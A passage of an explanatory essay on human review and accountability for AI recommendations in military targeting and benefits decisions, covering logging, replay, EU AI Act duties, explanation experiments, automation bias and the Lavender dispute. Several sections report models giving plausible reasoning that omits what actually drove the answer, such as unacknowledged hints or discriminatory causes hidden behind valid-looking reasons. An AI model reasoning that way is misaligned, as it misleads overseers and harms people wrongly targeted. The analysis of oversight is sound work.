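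Replay is much harder with language models, such as the one US commanders used in Maven to produce and rank target lists. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "depot" has a probability of 60% and "warehouse" 40%, two runs can describe the same building differently, and the word picked affects the rest of the text.

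The usual remedy is to generate all the random choices from one short number, called a seed, and save it. Developers can also switch off the randomness and always take the most likely word. Neither method guarantees the same output, because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. On a busy server, the order can vary with the number of other requests, and a tiny difference can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

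A supplier may also update or retire a hosted model, and the customer often has no copy. To reproduce a target list that Maven generated with Claude, the Pentagon would need the same version of Claude from Anthropic, which it has since barred as a supplier.

Many systems search a database and add the passages they find to the model's instructions. If someone corrects the database before a replay, the replay will use different passages, which may no longer contain the error that led to the faulty recommendation.

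To make replay possible, an organization therefore has to save:

- the full text that went into the model, including hidden instructions and earlier messages
- the retrieved passages themselves, with the search query and the version of each document
- the exact model, or a contractual right to run it for as long as a challenge is possible
- the sampling settings, the seed, and details of the software and hardware
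- the complete output, including anything the system obtained from other tools.

Even then, one exact replay can mislead, because the saved seed may reproduce a recommendation that most other seeds would not have given. Running the case 100 times with different seeds gives a better picture. If the model picks the warehouse in 55 runs and leaves it out in 45, the recommendation depended a good deal on chance, and the office should look for better evidence before acting on it. This test requires the original model and documents, but not the original seed.

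*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) warns that a decision-maker can exploit the randomness in a program by rerunning it until it produces the result they want. An officer could ask a language model for a target list five times and file only the list that includes the warehouse they already wanted to strike. The software must therefore log all five requests automatically rather than rely on the officer to save them.

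### Committing to a rule in advance

A replay can show that today's copy of the software gives the recorded result, but a claimant may suspect that the agency wrote the rule after choosing her. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to exclude this possibility even when the rule must stay secret. Their example is a tax authority, which can't publish the signs of fraud it looks for without teaching people to avoid them. A corrupt authority could pick people to investigate and then adjust the rule until it selected them.

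The proposal relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency feeds a file into a program and gets a short commitment and an opening key. The commitment reveals nothing about the file, and the agency can't later open it to reveal a different file. The agency would proceed as follows:

1. Before it handles any cases, it publishes a commitment to its decision rule, for example in an official gazette.
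2. For each case, it makes one commitment to the inputs and another to the result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed result. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If someone challenges the result, a court can order the agency to hand over the files and opening keys, and can check that they match what it published.

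This would address a problem that has already occurred. Kroll and colleagues report that many US jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before use, but that in many cases updated, uncertified software has replaced the certified versions. With a published commitment, an outsider could have noticed the switch.

The method proves that the agency followed a rule, but not that the rule is lawful or sensible. A discriminatory rule would pass if it were fixed in advance and applied to everyone, and so would false inputs. An agency could also lose or destroy an opening key, and a court would then know that something was wrong but not what. The paper points out that the court could presume the missing file would have hurt the agency's case, as US courts may do when a party deliberately destroys evidence.

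When a person approves the recommendation, the proof covers only what the software did, because a caseworker's judgement is not a program that anyone can commit to in advance. Kroll and colleagues also concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Producing a proof takes more work as the amount of computation grows, so large language models are among the hardest cases.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* considers government access to encrypted data when the rules themselves are secret. Its record-keeping design prevents back-dating and lets the public verify audits of records it can't read. The design also supports accountable deletion, which would suit an agency that must eventually erase personal data. A military force could in principle use something similar to commit to its targeting thresholds before a campaign, but someone with clearance would still have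 to judge whether the thresholds were good.

### What the law requires as of late 2026

The most detailed legal duties are in the EU's AI Act, and they fall well short of the list above. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The main logging rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, or monitoring its operation. The rule does not list helping someone contest a decision among its purposes.

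Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits the match score, the threshold for a match, and the verifiers' reasons.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same rule for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. It also requires police to document in the case file each use of biometric identification on recorded material.

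Six months is short for a benefits dispute, since an agency may demand repayment years after making the payments. The agency could reasonably read an "appropriate" period as one that lasts at least until the last deadline for an appeal. It should also check its contracts, because the duty covers only logs under its control, and a contractor may hold the logs a challenger needs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers benefits systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use by those dates, the deadline is 2 August 2030. If an older system causes someone to lose a benefit in 2029, the agency may therefore have had no duty under the Act to log anything.

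Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it concerns quality management. Two logging standards are in development. The international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), went to a vote that closed in February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that it had reached its final draft by June, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comment. The European standard links the international standard's technical content to the Act.

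The international standard and the European draft both leave much to the developer's own view of risk. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes the international standard as intended for use with a risk management system. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists the use of risk management to identify which events to log among the European draft's requirements. A developer who doesn't consider appeals when assessing risk could therefore fail to log the information an appeal needs.

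These rules mostly don't apply to armed forces because, as Verfassungsblog explains, the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The nearest US equivalent is the "traceable" principle, one of the ethical principles for AI that the Defense Department adopted in 2020. Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit. That would help a challenger find out how developers built a model. But a force could arguably comply by documenting the model's design thoroughly, without recording what an officer saw before approving a strike.

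## Which explanations help a reviewer find an error

An officer with ten minutes can't read a full log of the warehouse case, so an explanation should pick out the parts that matter. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most explanations don't do this. According to the paper, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the reviewer check the answer, and checking must take less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

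### Why checking has to be cheap

Their main example is a maze. If software reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust the software or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

Even bad software can help if its explanations let a reviewer verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly and has software that gets only 10% right. If the explanations let her recognize every correct answer, she accepts those and classifies the other 90% herself, so her expected accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

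Most questions are harder to check. A drawn path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person needs to see the paths to all three. Similarly, an officer can't check that software has recommended the best of several strike plans if it explains only the plan it chose. And nobody can check a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

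Fok and Weld allow one exception, for explanations that expose a glaring fault, as when software diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because bad recommendations often come with credible reasons. A correct recommendation can also come with a bad reason, so a reviewer who spots a bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In the five where they judged that people could check the answer, people and software together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score was enough. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves after the results were known.

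Two of the 24 come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote. The team recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with help from software about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw the software's answer and its confidence score, and others also saw highlighted words or a written reason. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% without them and 88% with the software's main reasons highlighted. On beer reviews and law questions, these explanations made people more likely to accept the software's answer whether it was right or wrong, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the software's mistakes there unaided.

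*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed that making advice easier to check can reduce over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong advice. Its 731 participants had to pick the correct one of a maze's four exits, using software whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the software was wrong, its path ran through a wall. Compared with an answer alone, a highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but not on smaller ones, where it saved less work. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't reduce it. Paying people 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance.

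In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result is of limited use because the designers knew where each mistake was, and software can't mark an error it hasn't detected. It can still flag warning signs, such as two sources that disagree.

### Newer experiments with language models

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is the recent experiment most like office work. It gave 208 online workers eight factual claims each, with a language model's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and could open two source documents in the same window. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. All participants could use the verdict or ask for more research.

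Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the explanations made no significant difference to these rates. The explanations did lead people to read less. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Reading less did no measurable harm in the experiment, but the researchers had checked and edited the explanations. In a live system, an explanation may omit the one page that contradicts it, and fewer reviewers will open that page.

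The location of the documents also seems to matter. Warren and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, so location may not account for the whole gap. Still, the contrast is a reason to put the satellite image next to the recommendation instead of in another system, since doing so takes little effort.

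Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, and participants complained. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its language and format, and some trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Reviewers who are given a link to a document but not its source are likely to guess in the same way.

A fluent argument for the answer may be worse than no explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to science and math problems that few of them could solve. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

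| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people shown traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The arguments for and against seemed to prevent errors best, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven points. People's opinions were also a poor guide to which explanations prevent errors, since they most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, and the group shown it accepted the most wrong answers.

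In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. They planted single errors in a model's reasoning and showed it to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct examples. With the most popular format, which sets out a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct examples. Each person judged only one problem per format, so each percentage is based on fewer than 50 answers. The planted errors were also visible in the text, unlike a missing fact.

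None of these participants were officials or soldiers doing their jobs. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) studied a government use, but it measured citizens' trust, which rose with any form of explanation. If any explanation raises trust, higher trust is not evidence that an explanation helps people find errors.

Experiments with working professionals are feasible. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which child-protection workers saw an algorithm's risk scores for some households and not for others. A benefits agency could test explanations the same way. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers worked through 12 simulated emergencies with no AI support, with information from an AI system, or with information and recommendations. A targeting cell could copy that design and put an outdated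 image or a wrong address in some of the target folders.

### When the stated reasoning leaves out the cause

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them do their task. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, which a reviewer can easily mistake for faithful ones.

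Cornish and Rogers tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The rates will differ for other models and tasks, but a reviewer who finds no mention of an influence in the reasoning can't conclude that it had no effect. Many reviewers also don't see the full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary.

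Suppose a language model recommends a warehouse for the target list, citing 14 trucks a night and guards at the gate. An officer checks both facts and finds them correct. But the target folder also contains a note that the commander expects to see the warehouse on the list, and the note may have affected the recommendation. To find out, someone has to run the case many times with the note and many times without it. If the model lists the warehouse in 55 of 100 runs with the note and 12 of 100 without it, the note strongly affected the recommendation, even if the stated reasoning never mentions it.

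Fok and Weld think that in a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its answer matters less than whether a reviewer can check it. A valid path through a maze is valid however the software found it. This is right for a question of fact, and it suggests reading a model's reasoning as a list of claims to check, not as a record of what caused the answer. This approach works less well when the cause is the problem. A model might flag claimants because they have foreign surnames and then cite their late paperwork. If the paperwork is late, a caseworker who checks it will find nothing wrong, even though the agency ignores late paperwork from everyone else.

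### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a different design, called evaluative AI. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as software that presents competing hypotheses, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. For the warehouse, the hypotheses might be a depot, a food store, and a building that holds both. The trucks would be weak evidence because they fit all three, while an entry on an aid agency's list would favor the food store.

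In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea on 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The groups differed significantly in how much evidence they required, but not in overall accuracy.

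Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. In targeting terms, let H be the share of real depots that an officer approves and F the share of civilian buildings that the officer approves by mistake. Z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0. Then:

- d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) measures how well the officer tells depots from civilian buildings.
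- c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)] measures how much evidence the officer requires. A lower c means less evidence.

People who saw a recommendation had a c 0.19 lower than people working alone, and those who also saw an explanation had a c 0.34 lower than people working alone. The evidence display caused no significant change when it was shown without a recommendation.

A drop of 0.34 in c can matter a good deal. If d′ stays the same, an officer who approved 69% of depots and 31% of civilian buildings would now approve 80% of depots and 44% of civilian buildings. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would fall only from 69% to 68%, but the officer would approve 13 more of every 100 civilian buildings.

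The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and they were already cautious, so a lower standard wasn't necessarily worse for them. They also took longer when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, at 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 with a bare recommendation. At those speeds, a caseworker with 300 cases would need about four hours instead of under two and a half. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Someone also has to choose the hypotheses, and an officer may never consider "food store" if it isn't on the screen.

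### What a reviewer can check in the time available

None of these experiments compares all the common designs under different time limits. The table below therefore gives estimates of what an operator could check about the warehouse, based on the argument that checking must take little time and effort.

| Design | In thirty seconds | In five minutes | In an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Whether an absurd factor dominates | Whether the heaviest inputs match the folder | How the score changes with corrected inputs |
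| Similar past cases | Whether the cases are obviously different, such as ports | Whether anyone confirmed what those buildings were | How often the model was wrong about such buildings |
| Links to source images or documents | Whether the image shows the right building | Whether one night's truck count is right | Whether the full count is right, and where the trucks went |
| Age of each source | Whether the newest image is too old | Whether an old sighting has a new entry date | Whether fresh intelligence agrees |
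| List of missing data | Whether someone skipped the no-strike check | What the no-strike list shows | Whether an aid agency or another command has the missing record |
| Evidence for and against each option | What the main objection is | Whether its source supports it | Whether the software left out an option |

Feature weights, such as LIME's, help least in finding errors, because even an operator with an hour to study them learns mostly about the model and not about the warehouse. A bar chart of these weights largely fits the criticism that Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) make of most work on AI explanation in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*: it is technical, covers only the model's internal operation, and gives people no way to change anything.

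Data dates and notices of missing data seem most useful to a hurried reviewer. An operator can read "newest image: 94 days old" or "no-strike list: not checked" in a few seconds, and either can justify a pause, though neither can show that the warehouse is a depot. Source links become more useful when the reviewer has five minutes. Past cases need confirmed outcomes, so they may be more useful to a benefits agency than to a targeting cell.

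### The case for opaque but well-tested systems

Some people would rely on test results instead of explanations. If software has been right 99.999% of the time and the reviewer 60%, Fok and Weld agree that an unsure reviewer should follow the software, even if it later turns out to be wrong. An explanation could give the reviewer a bad reason to reject good advice.

The argument still applies when the gap is smaller. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, on yes-or-no questions where their errors are independent. In 100 cases, their answers will differ about 23 times. The software will be right in about 19 of those and the reviewer in about four. A reviewer who followed their own judgement every time would therefore fix about four errors and create about 19.

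Test results can't settle a disputed case because, as Huang and Grote point out, the challenger claims to be one of the exceptions the software gets wrong. Fok and Weld add that someone who relies only on the software's past performance can never do better than the software alone.

The 19 mistakes in the example come from a reviewer who has only a general impression. A reviewer who has traced 11 of the 14 trucks to the dairy next door has a fact that the software lacked, and the software's average accuracy is not a reason to dismiss it. To find that fact, the reviewer needed a link to the images and their dates, which an office can supply even if nobody can explain how the model works.

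## How much checking the available time allows

Checking a recommendation, for example by tracing trucks to a dairy, takes longer than pressing "approve". If an office receives 1,000 recommendations a day and spends 20 seconds on each, one person can finish them in under six hours. At 30 minutes each, the work takes 500 hours and requires about 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

Sixty-three reviewers would be a small number for an army, though a lot for a small benefits office. CENTCOM's total of over 13,000 targets by 6 April averages about 340 a day. Checking each for half an hour would have occupied about 22 people, compared with the more than 2,000 in the 2003 targeting cell.

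Extra staff can't remove the wait, however, because a 30-minute check by one person delays each strike by 30 minutes no matter how many reviewers the office has. Queues add to that delay. If the 63 reviewers work in three shifts, with 21 on duty at any time, and 200 recommendations arrive together, the last one waits four and a half hours before anyone opens it. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Checking each decision for half an hour would take 500 reviewers working at once. A cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision.

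### When a review is worth the delay

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and f the share of sound ones that they refuse by mistake. Suppose e is 10%, s is 30% and f is 5%. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100) | 30 | 70 |
| Sound (900) | 45 | 855 |

The review cuts the error rate among approved recommendations from 10% to 7.6% (70 of 925). Of the 75 refusals, 45 are mistakes, so a manager who looks only at refusals may conclude that the reviewers do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong approval.

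Let H be the harm of acting on a wrong recommendation, L the loss from refusing a sound one, and D the average cost of reviewing a recommendation, including the delay. Review is worth it if

e × s × H > (1 − e) × f × L + D.

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.03H > 0.045L + D. If the delay does no harm, review is worthwhile when a wrong strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target. In the warehouse example, it was four times as bad, so review gains 0.12L and loses 0.045L. Review is then worthwhile as long as D is below 0.075L, or 7.5% of the loss from missing a real depot.

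For a benefits agency, D is usually small. Waiting a week to stop an overpayment costs about a week's overpayment, while a person whose benefit is wrongly stopped may lose their home. An agency that says it has no time to check usually means it has too few staff. For soldiers under artillery fire, D can be larger than everything else in the formula. Delay can also make a sound recommendation wrong, because a launcher may drive away and a family may park in its place.

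Better software weakens the case for the same review. If e falls to 1% and nothing else changes, a wrong strike has to be 16.5 times as bad as a missed target before review does more good than harm, even with no delay. This is a serious argument for not reviewing the recommendations of accurate software. But an office can also reduce f, for example by letting reviewers send a doubtful case for another look instead of rejecting it.

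The hardest number to find is s, because an office rarely learns about the errors its reviewers missed. Auditors can estimate it by planting known errors. The formula also treats s as fixed, but automation bias probably makes it depend on how good the software is.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias lowers s, because people follow wrong advice or miss what the machine fails to flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) contrasts it with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Algorithm aversion raises f.

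People have died both when operators deferred to automated systems and when they acted against them. In 2003, Patriot air-defense systems were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a habit of deferring to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

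Much of the early evidence came from simulated cockpits. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events it failed to flag. They also followed its advice when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So s may fall as e does, and a reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row will find it hard to notice the next bad one.

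Horowitz and Kahn tested a military task on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. Moderate familiarity may therefore be riskier than very little, though these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to take advice.

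Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

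This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The surveys were three years apart, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and cadets are not yet officers working through a queue of targets. The cadets responded sensibly to one cue, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The 1,592 trials in the public sample are about as many as all the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, so they seem to include cases where people already had the right answer and kept it, which doesn't show aversion to the advice.

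People did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians and displayed for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a robot agree or disagree at random, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

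| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task bears no resemblance to real targeting procedures and wasn't very stressful. Participants also had only their memory to check against, because the marked image had gone. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. An officer who has time to reopen the satellite image is in a better position.

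People may be more wary of moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the participants were describing their own reasoning, and someone who defers to a machine may not notice or admit it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure, so claims that a particular review time is enough are still guesses. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more obscured images. Holbrook and colleagues rushed the viewing but then let people take as long as they liked to decide. A more useful experiment would give officers the same target folders for 20 seconds, five minutes or half an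 hour, and measure s and f each time.

### What the Air Force's planning exercises measured

The US Air Force has compared people working with and without AI in a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second exercise, in July 2025, seven teams built software to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said some of the software's options were unusable, giving the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

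The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account of the same exercise. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised an algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. It also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 20 seconds per solution, an officer would need 100 minutes to check the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem. An officer who checked only the preferred option would have to trust the software that the others were no better.

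The third exercise, also in 2025, went better. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of these were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best software with typical human performance. Weather had caused trouble in the second exercise, but the simulation could not fully include it in the third, so people simulated it by hand. The organizers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. A hurried reviewer is more likely to miss a subtle error than an absurd plan.

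These figures measure how good the options were but not how often crews caught the bad ones, so they provide an estimate of e but not of s or f.

### The military case for speed

Still, 48% is a poor score. People make serious errors without these systems, which critics of military AI sometimes overlook. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Large staffs and rigorous procedures didn't prevent either. If software makes fewer errors than people do, slowing it to the pace of the old process could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers.

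Supporters also argue that automation frees time for judgement. A Canadian officer who took part in the third exercise told Henley that automation would leave more time for "the human aspects of warfare." Elizabeth Frost, the research lead for the latest exercise, similarly said that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's cognitive resources (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

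Faster software could plausibly leave more time for checking. If it writes a plan in eight seconds that used to take 16 minutes, the crew has almost 16 minutes to check it. But if the commander asks for eight times as many plans, each gets less than two minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to make military planning faster and less labor-intensive while preserving human judgement, but time saved can't go to checking if it is used for something else. So far, the XVIII Airborne Corps has used the best-known gains from Maven to do the work with about 20 people, and the Army hopes to use them to make 1,000 decisions an hour, neither of which gives anyone longer to look at a target.

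Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends partly on how a military force uses the time AI saves, which the force could show by publishing its average review time per target alongside its strike totals.

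### The dispute over Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives a disturbing account of hurried review, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It describes Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza, as rating almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart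 from being a stamp of approval." A separate check covered the expected harm to bystanders.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The check B. describes could catch an error only if the marked person was a woman. Spending 20 minutes on the same question wouldn't have caught any errors among the men. A team of 100 analysts could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in a little over three weeks, so a proper check was less impractical than it sounds.

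The sample was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. If it included 400 people, the true error rate could easily have been from 7% to 13%. More importantly, the sample applied to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." A lower threshold lets in weaker cases, so the error rate among the added names was probably higher than the one the army had measured.

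The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it denies using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people confirmed as lawful targets. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. UPI (2024) reports that on 7 April 2024 a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to gather and analyse information.

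Some of this conflict may arise because the IDF cites what its directives require while the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. But the accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science center described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, which sounds much like prediction. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

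The claim about 20 seconds is less certain. Kahn and colleagues consider it probably incorrect, citing later Washington Post reporting, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. That would move responsibility up the chain of command, but it wouldn't make the checks better. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes Israel's use of AI as more about speed than accuracy, but notes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Logs of review times and of what each analyst opened would do much to settle the question.

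### Ways to gain time

Targets are easiest to check before an operation starts. Five people could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 fixed sites in under three working weeks. These checks go out of date, so someone has to look again before the strike, as the missing records in the Minab case suggest. Spending five minutes per site looking for changes would take 11 people one shift. Early checks can't cover targets that appear during the fighting, but they leave more reviewers free to check those.

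An office can also spend more time on some cases than on others. Suppose it has 100 reviewer-hours for 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that reviewers catch 10% of errors when they spend just under two minutes on each case, 30% with six minutes and 80% with half an hour. Spending six minutes on every case catches 30 errors. If the office instead spends half an hour on each of the 150 cases it considers most doubtful and just under two minutes on each of the rest, the result depends on how well it picks them. If those 150 contain half the errors, it catches 45. If it picks no better than chance, it catches about 20, fewer than if it treated every case alike. The software's confidence is a risky guide, because a model that is wrong about warehouses in ports may be very confident about them. Old data, conflicting sources and unusual locations are probably better signs that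 a case needs more time.

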